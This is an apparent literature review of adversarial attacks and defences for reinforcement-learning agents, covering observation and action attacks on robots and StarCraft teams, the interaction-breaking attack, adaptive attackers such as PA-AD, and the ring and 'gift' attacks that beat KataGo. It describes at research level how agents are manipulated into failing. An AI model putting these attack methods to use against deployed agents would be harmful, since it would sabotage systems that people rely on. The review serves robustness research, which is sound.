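In most tasks, agents trained with an attacker coped better than ordinary ones when random actions replaced some of their own or when the robot's mass changed. They also did better with no disturbance. One reason may be that the attacker forces the agent to explore, since these agents beat the baseline even without the random noise that normally makes an agent try new actions. The main tests did not include a worst-case attacker, so they are better evidence of general robustness than of security.

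The method failed on the inverted pendulum, where the agent has to balance a pole. Agents trained under the complete-takeover attack did worse than ordinary agents. Tessler and colleagues offer two explanations: they had tuned the settings on Hopper, and a strong attacker may make balancing impossible, which leaves the agent with little to learn from.

To test whether the perturbed data themselves matter, they also kept the robust update rule but collected experience without the attacker. When the attacker exerted a constant partial influence, most of the benefit remained. When the attacker took over completely at random moments, the benefit required both the update rule and experience collected under attack. This fits the two-robot example, where the choice of what to learn from the data mattered as much as the data.

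Kazari and Dán mention a 2020 method by Vinitsky and colleagues that trains against a population of attackers, but object that preparing for the worst case can make agents too cautious. Ayabe and colleagues returned to perturbations fixed in advance. They multiply the command to each joint by a factor that stays constant for an episode, so a joint might receive 20% too little torque throughout. In the harmful version, a search algorithm looks for the factors that damage the policy most.

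The table gives their scores under each perturbation, where 0 is the score of a random policy and 100 is that of an expert. Factors could change a command by up to 30%, or up to 50% for Ant.

| Task | Perturbation | Offline training only | Extra training, no perturbation | Extra training on this perturbation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | Random | 62.9 | 78.5 | 95.8 |
| Hopper | Harmful | 13.7 | 16.7 | 83.5 |
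| HalfCheetah | Random | 75.0 | 73.4 | 82.7 |
| HalfCheetah | Harmful | 12.1 | 41.0 | 55.3 |
| Ant | Random | 86.6 | 103.4 | 104.6 |
| Ant | Harmful | −21.0 | 32.9 | 91.6 |

The middle column of scores controls for extra training in the simulator, which helps even without perturbations. For Ant under random factors, extra training accounts for nearly all of the improvement. Under harmful factors, training on the perturbation added between 14 and 67 points beyond extra training alone. Hopper's clean score fell from 111.1 to 84.3 after training on harmful factors, but it also fell to 88.5 after extra training without perturbations, so most of the loss did not come from the harmful factors.

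### What the training achieved for observations

In 2022, Wang compared defences on three Atari games, using single agents trained with PPO for 100 million steps. The attack changes each pixel by at most 4 on a scale from 0 to 255 to push the policy as far as possible from its normal choices. In Wang's own method, ATPA, the agent acts on attacked frames throughout training. The augmentation baseline follows a 2017 method by Mandlekar and colleagues, in which the agent acts on clean frames and the share of perturbed frames in its training data rises gradually to one half.

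| Game | Test | Ordinary PPO | Augmentation | ATPA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Boxing | No attack | 99.4 | 96.9 | 98.2 |
| Boxing | Wang's attack | −5.7 | 82.7 | 97.6 |
| SpaceInvaders | No attack | 2,836 | 2,395 | 2,719 |
| SpaceInvaders | Wang's attack | 63 | 2,000 | 2,558 |
| Carnival | No attack | 4,387 | 3,781 | 4,586 |
| Carnival | Wang's attack | 542 | 3,575 | 4,506 |

Augmentation worked well here. The attack almost disabled ordinary agents, but augmented agents kept 84% to 95% of their clean scores. ATPA kept 94% to 99%.

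The gap between the two methods is harder to interpret. In Carnival, augmented agents scored 931 points less than ATPA agents under attack, but they also scored 805 points less without one, so most of the gap reflects weaker play in general. Wang suspects overfitting, because the augmented agents had reached about 4,500 points in Carnival during training. The methods also differ both in how many frames they perturb and in whether the agent acts on the perturbed frames, and the comparison can't separate these effects. Wang reimplemented the baseline with ATPA's settings, which may not have suited it.

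The same approach also worked for teams. Under FGSM attacks on three StarCraft maps, Lee and colleagues' FGSM-trained teams won 96% to 99% of their games, while ordinary QMIX teams won 58% to 76%.

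## Does protection against one attack carry over to others?

Attackers can choose their method, so a team that withstands FGSM may still lose to another attack. To test this, Lee and colleagues trained nine kinds of team and ran each against the same five attacks on six StarCraft maps. Training on FGSM helped a good deal against Wolfpack (which attacks one agent and then its helpers), only slightly against EGA (which uses trained attackers to force a few harmful actions per game), and hardly at all against a new attack that the paper introduces.

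### An attack on the links between teammates

The new attack, called interaction-breaking, tries to stop two groups of agents from influencing each other. It measures influence by mutual information, which is how much knowing one thing reduces uncertainty about another:

I(X; Y | Z) = H(X | Z) − H(X | Y, Z)

H is entropy, a measure of uncertainty, and Z is what is already known. Suppose two marines face two enemies and each marine is equally likely to shoot at either. The mutual information between their choices is one bit if they always pick the same target, because one choice then reveals the other, and zero if they choose independently.

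The attack splits the team into a group G₁ and a group G₂ that is at least as large. The influence of G₂'s actions on G₁ then has two parts:

I(next observations of G₁; actions of G₂ | actions of G₁, history) + I(actions of G₁; actions of G₂ | history)

The observation attack reduces the first part. It zeroes the entries in G₁'s observations that depend most on what G₂ does. To find them, a network learns to predict an agent's next observation from its own action and a teammate's. If an entry becomes much harder to predict when a random action replaces the teammate's real one, the entry carries information about that teammate. For one marine cut off from seven others on the map 8m, the attack zeroes 35 of the 80 entries. In the example that Lee and colleagues plot, these entries describe the other marines, so in practice the attack hides each group from the other.

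The action attack reduces the second part. Another network predicts G₂'s actions from G₁'s, and the attack forces each agent in G₁ to take the available action with the lowest estimated mutual information. In the games the paper analyses, this action was a retreat. Attacks that minimise value often made units move back and forth, which the paper attributes to QMIX's unreliable estimates for poor actions.

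The defence, interaction-breaking adversarial learning (IBAL), trains a QMIX team under this attack. Each game starts with a new random split that puts between zero and K agents in G₁. K is 1 on the three smaller maps and 4 on the others. The probability of an action attack is drawn from a range that starts at 1/K. The top of the range rises by 10% at a time, to a maximum of 1, as long as the team wins at least 80% of its games. IBAL took about 18% longer to train than ordinary QMIX, compared with 15% for FGSM training.

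### What carried over on the six maps

The comparison includes ordinary QMIX, IBAL, three teams trained by plain augmentation, and four that use other defences. One augmented team trains with random noise in its observations, one with random actions, and one with FGSM. Among the other four, ATLA trains against a learned observation attacker, ROMANCE against EGA, and WALL against Wolfpack. ERNIE penalises a policy when small changes in its input cause large changes in its output.

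The table gives win rates in percent, averaged over the six maps. The "random" test combines noisy observations with random actions.

| Training | No attack | Random | FGSM | EGA | Wolfpack | Interaction-breaking |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary QMIX | 97 | 72 | 74 | 68 | 40 | 6 |
| Random noise | 97 | 80 | 87 | 73 | 55 | 5 |
| Random actions | 97 | 78 | 79 | 81 | 60 | 5 |
| FGSM | 97 | 84 | 97 | 71 | 61 | 9 |
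| ATLA | 97 | 81 | 91 | 68 | 63 | 11 |
| ERNIE | 97 | 81 | 85 | 72 | 55 | 7 |
| ROMANCE | 98 | 83 | 84 | 89 | 64 | 14 |
| WALL | 98 | 85 | 89 | 92 | 92 | 14 |
| IBAL | 99 | 89 | 93 | 93 | 86 | 86 |

The contrast is sharpest on 3m, where three marines fight three others. FGSM-trained teams won 96.3% of their games there under FGSM, 45.8% under EGA, 46.9% under Wolfpack and 1.0% under the interaction-breaking attack. Across all six maps, FGSM training restored almost all the wins that the undefended team had lost to FGSM. It restored about a third of those lost to Wolfpack, a tenth of those lost to EGA and less than a twentieth of those lost to the interaction-breaking attack.

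FGSM training raised the win rate against Wolfpack on every map, by 8 to 28 percentage points. Against EGA, it raised the win rate on four maps and lowered it on two, including a drop of 17 points on 3m. The small gain against the interaction-breaking attack comes almost entirely from one map, 3s_vs_3z, where the win rate rose from 6.2% to 24.0%. On the other five maps, the average win rate was about 6% with or without FGSM training.

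Training on random noise or random actions gave no protection against the interaction-breaking attack but helped against others. Random noise raised the win rate under FGSM from 74% to 87%, and random actions raised it under EGA from 68% to 81%. Each worked best against attacks on the part of the loop it altered, either observations or actions. The one exception was FGSM training, which alters only observations but protected teams from Wolfpack's forced actions about as well as random-action training did. Protection can therefore carry over from observation attacks to action attacks.

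The severity of the training attack is a better predictor, because protection seems to carry over from severe attacks to milder ones much more readily than the reverse. WALL teams, trained on Wolfpack, won 92% of their games under the milder EGA, slightly more than teams trained on EGA. Teams trained on EGA won only 64% under Wolfpack. IBAL teams, trained on the most harmful attack, had an average win rate over the six maps of about 86% or higher under every attack.

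IBAL is still not the best defence against every attack. Under FGSM, the FGSM-trained teams did better on five of the six maps and won 97% overall, to IBAL's 93%. Under Wolfpack, WALL did better on four maps and won 92% overall, to IBAL's 86%. A developer who knew which attack to expect would do better to train on it.

### How precise are these results?

Lee and colleagues ran all the rival methods themselves, using the official code for ERNIE, ROMANCE and WALL. They chose IBAL's main settings from tests in which one unit was disabled, then compared IBAL with its rivals under the same condition, which gives it some advantage in that comparison.

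The figures for ordinary QMIX can be checked against the earlier Wolfpack paper, which came from largely the same group. QMIX's average win rate under the Wolfpack attack was 39% there and 40% here, but the results for single maps differ by up to 19 points. The six-map averages are therefore more reliable than the result for any single map.

Some cells also seem to be based on fewer games than the five random seeds suggest. The 1.0% win rate on 3m has a standard deviation of 1.8, which matches one win in three rounds of 32 games. Five such rounds could average 0.6% or 1.3%, but not 1.0%. Many other results under the interaction-breaking attack fit the same pattern. Having so few games hardly matters for a gap between 9% and 86%, but it makes a difference of three points meaningless.

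The choice of attacker settings can distort such a table too. *Robust Policy Optimization via Adversarial Importance Sampling* (2026) ran 432 versions of one learned attack against six single-agent defences and found that settings which beat one defence often failed against others. A high win rate may therefore mean only that the attacker was badly tuned for that team.

### Missing and weakened units

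Lee and colleagues also tested disturbances that don't need an attacker. They disabled one or two randomly chosen units, or started the battle with all the team's units at reduced health.

With one unit disabled, ordinary QMIX teams won 25% of their games on average. Teams trained on noise, random actions or FGSM won 31% to 33%, and IBAL teams won 80%. Results varied widely between maps. On 1c3s5z, where the team has nine units, ordinary QMIX still won 81%. On 3m, with one marine disabled, even IBAL won only 25%, and no other method won more than 3%.

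IBAL teams reorganised when a unit stopped working. On 8m, weak marines fell back while a healthier one held the front, and the survivors then focused their fire on one enemy. Under the interaction-breaking attack on MMM, badly hurt units followed the retreating medivac, were healed and returned to the fight.

The protection from augmentation carried over better to reduced health. With 15% less health, ordinary QMIX won 66% of games on average, noise-trained teams 71%, teams trained on random actions 67%, FGSM-trained teams 77% and IBAL teams 88%. With 20% less health, ordinary QMIX won 24%, FGSM-trained teams 33% and IBAL teams 55%.

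Much of this fall came from the maps with only marines, probably because of the game's rules. A marine has 45 health points and loses six to each enemy marine's shot. It dies on the eighth shot at full health, on the seventh with 10% or 15% less health, and on the sixth with 20% less. On 3m, ordinary QMIX won 56.3%, 62.0% and 1.7% of games under the 10%, 15% and 20% reductions. The first two conditions are almost equally hard because a marine dies on the seventh shot in both, yet the team trained on random actions won 41.7% in one and 66.7% in the other. Differences of that size between single results are therefore weak evidence of a real effect.

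### Other games and another algorithm

The near-total failure against the interaction-breaking attack is less general than the six-map table suggests. Lee and colleagues repeated parts of the comparison on SMACv2, which varies the units and starting positions from game to game, and on Level-Based Foraging. In the foraging game, agents collect food on a grid, and some items require several agents to stand next to them and load together. They also replaced QMIX with MAPPO on three of the original maps.

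The table shows average success under the interaction-breaking attack, in percent.

| Training | SMACv2, three scenarios | Foraging, 5, 10 and 15 agents | MAPPO, three StarCraft maps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 9 | 53 | 7 |
| Random noise | 17 | 56 | 14 |
| Random actions | 21 | 59 | 15 |
| FGSM | 17 | 66 | 29 |
| IBAL | 44 | 87 | 96 |

In all three settings, every form of augmentation gave some protection on average. FGSM training helped MAPPO more than it helped QMIX. On 2s3z, it raised the win rate under the attack from 11% to 45% for MAPPO, but only from 3% to 6% for QMIX. The attack was less destructive in foraging, where even undefended teams succeeded about half the time.

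These checks are smaller than the main experiment. The averages and standard deviations for SMACv2 and MAPPO mostly match what two rounds of 32 games would produce. In one SMACv2 scenario, the FGSM-trained team won 70% of its games under FGSM and 57% without an attack, which is hard to explain except by chance. IBAL's lead is too large to be explained by this much noise, but the ranking of the three forms of augmentation could be due to chance.

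### Is the obstacle the kind of attack or its strength?

These results don't rule out that practice with unreliable inputs could prepare a team for a breakdown of cooperation, because the interaction-breaking attack also has a much larger budget. FGSM and the random noise make only small changes to one agent's observation at a time. The interaction-breaking attack wipes out entries completely, for both groups at once, and forces actions as well.

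The attack forces actions especially often on the three smaller maps. In testing, it alters actions with probability 1/K, and K is 1 on these maps, so it controls one unit at every step. In the Wolfpack paper's settings, EGA and Wolfpack could each alter only four actions in a whole game of 3m.

A unit that has to retreat all game is of little use to its team. Ordinary QMIX won 0%, 6.2% and 3.1% of its games on the three smaller maps under the interaction-breaking attack, and 0%, 5.2% and 0% when one unit was disabled. Losing one unit would therefore be enough to explain the attack's effect, and win rates this close to zero can't show whether hiding the groups from each other did additional harm.

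Teams can still win under this attack, since IBAL teams won between 78% and 92% of battles on these maps. But unlike the augmented teams, IBAL teams had practised with one member out of action for a whole game. Random-action training interferes in only some steps and keeps switching victims, so it forces each marine on 3m to act at random in about one step in ten, and rarely for several steps in a row.

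In one of IBAL's ablations (tests that change one part of a method at a time), Lee and colleagues kept the groups and forced actions but changed what happened to the selected observation entries during training. The table shows the resulting win rates.

| Change to the selected entries in training | 8m | MMM |
|---|---|---|
| Set to zero, as in IBAL | 88.4% | 88.7% |
| Random noise | 78.1% | 71.9% |
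| FGSM | 38.5% | 77.6% |

The paper labels this as a test with one unit disabled. However, IBAL's two scores match its results under the interaction-breaking attack, not those with one unit disabled, which are 87.0% and 92.7%. Teams trained only on noise in one agent's observation won 6% of their games on 8m and none on MMM under the interaction-breaking attack. If this test used the same attack, adding the groups and forced actions to noise raised those rates to 78% and 72%, so most of the protection would not depend on hiding teammates completely. If the printed label is right, noise with groups and forced actions still beats plain noise on 8m, by 78% to 10%, but the two are equal on MMM.

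In another ablation, on 8m with one unit disabled, win rates dropped substantially when training left out either the hidden observations or the forced actions, which suggests that both parts of the attack contribute. Hiding randomly chosen entries still helped, but less than hiding the ones with the most mutual information.

More severe training did not always help. Teams learned less robust policies when K or the number of hidden entries was too large. The best K was 1 on 2s3z, where teams have five agents, while 8m teams coped well with values up to 4.

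A cleaner test would train a team on random actions forced on the same unit throughout a game, with as many altered actions as in the interaction-breaking attack. If that team also withstood the new attack, strength and duration would explain most of the failure to transfer. None of the nine methods trains a team this way. The tables show only that augmentation with small, brief disturbances gave QMIX teams on SMAC little protection against a large, lasting one.

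### Other evidence from teams

Protection can carry over well between small changes to the input. Ahmed trained the four grid robots partly on observations altered by FGSM or PGD, then tested them in 21 settings of five disturbances: FGSM, PGD, Gaussian noise, "salt-and-pepper" noise (which pushes random entries to their extremes) and the loss of input channels. The lowest success rate across the 21 settings rose from 2.5% to 59.2%, so the trained robots succeeded at least 59.2% of the time even under the three disturbances not used to alter their training observations. Performance without an attack did not suffer. The training also penalised the policy for reacting to small input changes, including random ones, so the result doesn't show what augmentation alone would achieve. None of the tests altered an action.

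A much larger study suggests that a team's robustness to one kind of disturbance does not reliably carry over to other kinds. *Empirical Study on Robustness and Resilience in Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* compares 13 disturbances and reports 82,620 experiments on 18 tasks, which involve robotic hands, drones, traffic control and power grids. The disturbances fall into three categories, affecting observations, actions or the environment. Robustness to one disturbance was significantly less correlated with robustness to another when the two came from different categories than when they came from the same one. Robustness to disturbances of a single agent was also a poor guide to robustness when all agents were affected.

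The paper calls these forms of robustness "uncorrelated", which goes too far, because a lower correlation is not necessarily zero. The policies also differed in settings such as learning rate and network type, and they were trained without perturbations. The study therefore shows that robustness acquired by accident tends to be narrow, but it did not test robustness acquired by augmentation. Two cases it cites are more relevant because they involve training against perturbations. EIR-MAPPO, trained to withstand action attacks, remained vulnerable to observation attacks. M3DDPG, trained on small perturbations of all agents, failed under large perturbations of one.

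### Evidence from single agents

Protection carried over more broadly in an early single-agent test than the StarCraft results might suggest. In *Delving into Adversarial Attacks on Deep Policies*, Kos and Song (2017) trained an agent to play the Atari game Pong without disturbances, then retrained it with either random noise or FGSM perturbations in every frame. They then froze its policy and attacked it with FGSM. Both kinds of retraining made the agent more resilient, and FGSM seemed to work better than noise. An agent retrained on FGSM also withstood perturbations much larger or smaller than those it had trained on.

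Kos and Song warned that the agent might still be vulnerable to other methods, such as attacks that use slower optimisation, but did not test this. Their evidence covers only transfer from noise to FGSM and between strengths of FGSM, in one simple game. They also mapped which action the network chose for inputs close to a single frame. Retraining seemed to break this map into even smaller regions, so the agent had apparently not learned a smoother response to its input.

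Later work suggests that protection transfers less well between attack strengths. In *Reward-Preserving Attacks For Robust Reinforcement Learning*, Schott, Gherbi and colleagues (2026) report that policies trained at one fixed strength cope poorly with much weaker or stronger attacks. Training at randomly varied strengths did better. They explain the difficulty with the example of an agent that has to cross a narrow bridge. A strong attack may do little harm on open ground, but on the bridge it prevents the agent from succeeding, and the agent learns nothing useful.

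Their own method adjusts the attack's strength to the situation. It estimates the best return the agent could still achieve under an attack of a given strength, then picks a strength that preserves a chosen share α of the gap between the worst case and normal play. For intermediate values of α, the resulting policies were robust to a wider range of strengths than policies trained at fixed or random strengths. Developers who use augmentation may therefore need to train with more than one value of ε.

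Korkmaz (2023), in *Adversarial Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning Requires Redefining Robustness*, tested whether robustness to calculated changes extends to ordinary changes in an image. She altered the brightness and contrast of Atari frames, blurred them, rotated or shifted them slightly, changed their perspective and added compression artefacts. She compared ordinary agents with agents trained by SA-DDQN and RADIAL, two methods meant to guarantee that small input changes won't affect the agent's choice.

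In the most striking result, the adversarially trained agent's performance collapsed over a wide range of brightness shifts, while the ordinary agent was almost unaffected. Korkmaz suggests that this may be due to spatial frequency. Calculated perturbations mostly add fine detail to an image, whereas a brightness change affects the whole image, so training an agent to resist those perturbations may leave it exposed to brightness changes.

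The rest of the evidence is more mixed. In the paper's main comparison, on the games BankHeist and Pong, most changes ruined the performance of all three kinds of agent, leaving little room for one to do worse than another. On a scale from 0 (no loss) to 1 (total collapse), the ordinary agent scored 0.98 when BankHeist frames were blurred, while SA-DDQN scored only 0.003. The size of each change was chosen in tests on ordinary agents, which may have made those agents look worse.

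Two later papers summarise this research in stronger terms. *Understanding and Diagnosing Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2024) says it shows that certified adversarial training limits generalisation. *Detecting Adversarial Directions in Deep Reinforcement Learning to Make Robust Decisions* (2023) adds that adversarially trained policies still have weaknesses that black-box attackers can exploit. The brightness results fit this view better than the blurring results. SA-DDQN and RADIAL add penalties to the training objective rather than simply mixing altered frames into the data, so the findings apply only indirectly to augmentation.

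*RoAd-RL* (Mohan, Kriegl and Schön, 2026), a recent benchmark, covers a broad range of attacks but provides little evidence on whether protection gained through training carries over from one attack to another. It tested 192 combinations of agents, attacks and defences in a moon-landing task and a driving task. All the defences were filters applied to observations after the agents had been trained, and the paper lists adversarial training and multi-agent tasks as future work.

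Even so, the benchmark shows how much a fixed defence's effectiveness can depend on the attack. One filter averages the last three observations. The scores below are for an agent trained with deep Q-learning in the moon-landing task. A score of 1 is the agent's performance without an attack or a filter.

| Attack | No filter | Averaging filter |
|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 0.793 | 0.805 |
| PGD | 0.848 | 0.871 |
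| JSMA | 0.920 | 0.885 |

The averaging filter helped slightly against FGSM and PGD but hurt performance under JSMA, which changes only a few entries. Its effect depended even more on the task. The three attacks had almost no effect on one driving agent, but the filter cut that agent's score nearly in half.

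## Does the protection hold when the attacker adapts?

Lee and colleagues ran the same five attack methods on every team, whatever defence the team had learned. An adaptive attacker acts after the defender has committed to a policy. With access to that policy, or to a simulator that contains the team, the attacker can search for an attack that works on that particular team.

### What a fair test requires

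If π is the defended policy, ν₀ the attack from its training and B the set of permitted attackers, then

min over ν in B of V(π, ν) ≤ V(π, ν₀)

A test against ν₀ therefore gives only an upper limit on the team's worst-case return. The limit is loose because training specifically raised V(π, ν₀). For example, the two robots at the crate coped with the attacker from their training but lost heavily once it switched to attacking the other robot. Adding attacks to the test can lower the limit but never raise it.

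Defensive distillation, which came from research on images, trains a second network to copy the output probabilities of a first, which smooths the boundaries between classes. Its inventors proposed it as a general defence, and others applied it to reinforcement learning. Carlini and Wagner then showed that stronger attacks still succeed against it, according to the survey *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning Through Adversarial Attacks and Training* (Schott, Delas et al., 2024).

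Attackers can adapt to different degrees. FGSM and PGD adapt a little, because they compute a new gradient for whatever network they attack, but they never plan beyond the current step. A learned attacker has to train afresh against each defended policy, and if this training fails, the policy can look more robust than it is. None of Ahmed's tests of the defended grid robots included a learned attacker. *Who Is the Strongest Enemy?* gives an example of failed training from the Atari game Pong, where an undefended agent normally scores 21. The attacker could change each pixel by at most 0.0002 on a scale from 0 to 1. The learned attacker of Zhang and colleagues reduced the score only to 20. A better search method, with the same pixel limit and the same number of training steps, reduced it to −21, the worst possible score.

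A fair test needs several attackers from different starting points. Zhang and colleagues attack each agent with six methods, some in many versions, so each agent faces hundreds of attackers, and they record its lowest score. Luck in training affects the defender too, so they train 21 agents for each defence and report the one with median robustness. The attack budget must also be the same for every defence, and for a learned attacker it should include the computation used to search for the attack as well as ε.

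### Single agents that fell to a better search

By this standard, training on observations perturbed by a fixed rule did poorly. Zhang and colleagues used four simulated robots to test a 2018 method by Pattanaik and colleagues, which computes the perturbations from the gradient of a value network. The table gives average rewards.

| Task | Ordinary agent, no attack | Ordinary agent, worst attack | Augmented agent, no attack | Augmented agent, worst attack |
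|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | 3,167 | 636 | 2,755 | 291 |
| Walker2d | 4,472 | 1,086 | 4,058 | 733 |
| Ant | 5,687 | −872 | 3,469 | −672 |
| HalfCheetah | 7,117 | −660 | 5,241 | 447 |

In two of the four tasks, the augmented agents did worse under the worst attack than agents with no defence. They did clearly better only in HalfCheetah, and in all four tasks they lost reward when there was no attack. One likely reason is that the training attack was weak, reducing an ordinary Ant agent's reward by only 13%.

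The weak value-network attack would also have overstated the robustness of a better defence, SA-PPO, which penalises a policy if small changes in its observation change its action much. Under that attack, SA-PPO agents kept at least 98% of their clean reward in every task. Under the learned attacker, they kept 83% in HalfCheetah but only 29% in Hopper.

ATLA, which alternates between training the agent and training an attacker, held up better until a stronger attack, PA-AD, appeared within the year. PA-AD is the search method from the Pong example. Its "director", trained by reinforcement learning, chooses how the agent's action should change, and its "actor" uses gradients to find the permitted observation that comes closest to producing that change. For the four-legged Ant robot, the director picks eight joint commands, whereas the earlier attacker had to pick changes to 111 observation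 entries. PA-AD needs the policy's weights, which the earlier attacker did not.

The next table compares PA-AD with the most harmful of four earlier attacks. All five attacks had the same limit on each observation entry. The ATLA agents are the strongest version, with memory and a smoothness penalty.

| Task | Defence | No attack | Worst earlier attack | PA-AD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | SA-PPO | 3,705 | 1,076 | 856 |
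| Hopper | ATLA | 3,291 | 1,772 | 1,232 |
| Walker2d | SA-PPO | 4,487 | 2,908 | 1,042 |
| Walker2d | ATLA | 3,842 | 3,239 | 1,224 |
| HalfCheetah | SA-PPO | 3,632 | 3,028 | 2,512 |
| HalfCheetah | ATLA | 6,157 | 4,806 | 2,576 |
| Ant | SA-PPO | 4,292 | 2,511 | −1,296 |
| Ant | ATLA | 5,359 | 3,765 | 220 |

In Ant, the same ATLA agent kept 70% of its reward under the worst earlier attack but only 4% under PA-AD. There is no obvious reason to expect augmented agents to do better, since they never train against an attacker that learns.

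*Who Is the Strongest Enemy?* also trains agents against PA-AD. In every task, these agents' lowest score across the five attacks was higher than that of the other defended agents, and in Ant it rose to 2,986. But in Hopper, the older learned attacker cut their score to 1,529, compared with 2,521 under PA-AD. The paper proves that PA-AD would find the most harmful attack if its search were perfect, but real searches aren't, and no single attack was the strongest against every agent. How these agents would do against a successor to PA-AD is unknown, and the ATLA agents looked about as safe before PA-AD existed as these do now.

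### Retraining against a hostile opponent

The most thorough retraining experiments come from contests between agents, where opponents make legal moves and don't corrupt anyone's observations or actions. The results therefore apply to augmentation only by analogy.

*Adversarial Policies* (Gleave, Dennis and colleagues, 2019) was the first such study. In one of its games, a simulated humanoid runner has to get past a blocker. A normal blocker won 47% of games. An adversarial blocker, trained against a runner whose policy was fixed, won 86%. It never stood up but lay on the ground in contorted positions, and the runner fell over without being touched. When the researchers hid the blocker's position from the runner, the runner won 99% of games against the same adversary.

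Gleave and colleagues then retrained the runner against this adversary. The retrained runner lost only about 10% of games to it, but could no longer play well against the normal blocker. Training against both opponents, as augmentation mixes clean and attacked games, largely prevented this decline. The normal blocker won 57% of games against the runner trained this way, compared with 48% before retraining. They then trained new adversaries against both retrained runners, and these won at least as often as the first adversary had.

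The new adversaries won differently, by lying down where the runner would trip over them. Gleave and colleagues find this hopeful because retraining seems to protect the runner from attacks that merely confuse it. They may be right, but they tried only one round of retraining.

In *Imitating Opponent to Win* (2022), victims retrained against a new, imitation-based adversary also did well against an older one. This may not show that protection transfers between adversaries, because the paper describes the training opponent as a mixture of the two, so the victims had probably faced the older adversary in training.

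### Repeated patches in Go

The humanoid runners may have been mediocre players to begin with, but KataGo, an open-source program, plays the board game Go far better than any human. In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) studied KataGo, which combines a neural network with a search through possible continuations. The number of "visits" measures how much it searches per move, and 64 visits are enough for superhuman play.

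In earlier work, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2023) trained an adversary that beat KataGo in 97% of games at 4,096 visits. It lures KataGo into forming a ring of stones and then captures the whole ring. The adversary otherwise plays so badly that it loses to amateurs.

KataGo's developer responded with what amounts to augmentation. From December 2022, a small share of the games that KataGo plays against itself in training (0.08% at first, later a few tenths of a percent) started from hand-built positions with such rings. Later networks defended well against the original adversary. The attackers then adapted:

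- In 2023, a retrained ring attacker won 47% of games at 4,096 visits against the May network.
- Against the December 2023 network, another ring attacker won 65% at 4,096 visits. A separate attacker found a new trick, in which KataGo gives away two stones for nothing and a rule against repeated positions stops it from recapturing. This "gift" attack won 91% at 512 visits.
- In February 2024, the developer added positions from both attackers to the training. By May, the ring attacker's win rate had dropped from 65% to 3%, and the gift attacker's from 91% to zero.
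- Yet another ring attacker then won 75% against the May 2024 network at 4,096 visits, and 56% at 65,536.

Tseng and colleagues also ran nine rounds of adversarial training themselves. In each round, KataGo played the latest attacker in 18% of its training games and itself in the rest, and then they trained a new attacker against the resulting network. Each defended network soon won more than 95% of games at 256 visits against the attacker it was training on, and the last one also beat all the earlier attackers. However, the new attacker trained against that last network still won 59% of games at 4,096 visits and 42% at 65,536. The defence also made KataGo somewhat weaker at ordinary play, since the original, undefended network won 66% of games against the final one.

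To imitate an outsider, the researchers trained two more attackers that never played against the intermediate networks. These attackers won 81% and 91% of games against the final network at 512 search visits, but only about 5% at 4,096. Reporting only one of these search settings would have made the defence look either useless or nearly complete.

The nine rounds also show that one failed attack is weak evidence of robustness. The attackers in rounds 5, 6 and 8 did badly against their targets, so those networks looked robust, but the last attacker beat all of them. Tseng and colleagues conclude that the earlier attackers had probably got stuck in training.

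Nearly all the successful attacks involved a ring. The rings differed in size or in the stones inside them, but a human player would hardly notice the differences, and an amateur who knows how to stop one of these attacks can stop the others. Replacing KataGo's type of neural network with a transformer didn't remove the weakness either, and a retrained attacker won 78% of games against the transformer. Tseng and colleagues mention a later hybrid of the two network types by Wu and colleagues (2024), which resisted ring positions better but was still vulnerable.

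### How close is the analogy?

The attacker's task is mathematically almost the same in both settings. Zhang and colleagues' observation attacker and the humanoid blocker both learn by ordinary reinforcement learning against a frozen victim. The defences are similar too, because KataGo's hand-built positions are difficult cases chosen in advance and mixed into the training data. The runner won when it couldn't see its opponent, which shows that an opponent can also do harm through the victim's observations, even when they are accurate.

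The settings differ in other ways, some of which make observation attacks easier to defend against and some harder. An attacker limited to ±0.1 per entry has far less room than a player who can steer a game anywhere the rules allow, so a defender might hope to cover more of what the attacker can do. Observation attacks also have no counterpart to tripping a runner. But the defence failed in Go even though Go is easier to defend in one respect. KataGo sees the whole board, can search ahead and always had a good reply available in these games, whereas an agent with a false observation may have no way to tell what the right action is.

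None of these contests involves a cooperative team. They most closely resemble action attacks, where a hijacked robot's teammates are in much the same position as the humanoid runner.

### Neutral bystanders in StarCraft

In a more recent study, *Neutral Agent-based Adversarial Policy Learning against Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Peng, Zheng and colleagues (2025) did attack cooperative teams. They added neutral units to StarCraft battles. These units belong to neither army and don't fight the victims, and they moved at random while the victim team trained. The researchers then froze the team's policy and trained the neutral units to make the team fail, rewarding them for damaging the team and causing delays. The team's win rate fell from 95% to 8% on the map 8m and from 96% to zero on MMM.

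To test the simple defence, Peng and colleagues retrained the victims against three of these attackers. The win rate under attack rose from 0% to 80%, but without an attack it fell from 95% to 35%. The retrained team had specialised in battles where the attackers were present. The result is rough, because the map named in the paper's text differs from the one in its table, and the retraining had not converged. The experiment also did not test adaptation, because the attackers' policies stayed fixed.

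The attackers did retrain against another defence, PATROL, which treats training as a game between the victim and its attacker. The test used a map where one marine fights another. With PATROL, the marine won 98% of battles without an attack, 82% under the original attack, and 38% after the attackers retrained. An undefended marine won 4% under the original attack, so some protection may have survived. However, the retraining test also changed the "adversarial density", which seems to mean the number of attackers, so part of the drop could come from that.

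CAMP, a defence against altered observations, barely helped on the same map, where the marine won 6% of battles under attack. Protecting against false inputs is evidently different from protecting against hostile behaviour, even if both kinds of attack work by confusing the policy.

### Is a costlier attack still a gain?

Defenders can reply that any defence can be broken, and that one is still worth having if it makes attacks harder. Tseng and colleagues measure this difficulty by defining a policy's robustness as the least computation needed to train an attacker that beats it in a given share of games. Experiments can only put an upper limit on this quantity, because an untried attack may need less computation.

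The table gives the compute they required, in days on one V100 GPU. The total includes training any earlier attacker that the new one started from.

| Target | Attacker | Visits | Attacker's win rate | Total cost | Of which new |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Undefended KataGo | Original ring attack | 4,096 | 97% | 2,223 | 2,223 |
| KataGo, December 2023 | Gift attack | 512 | 91% | 1,865 | about 1,700 |
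| KataGo, December 2023 | Ring attack | 4,096 | 65% | 4,476 | 1,098 |
| KataGo, May 2024 | Ring attack | 4,096 | 75% | 3,671 | 293 |
| Network after nine rounds | Ninth-round attacker | 4,096 | 59% | 7,337 | 1,005 in the last round |
| Network after nine rounds | First outsider | 512 | 81% | 1,401 | about 1,240 |
| Network after nine rounds | Second outsider | 512 | 91% | 2,434 | 211 |

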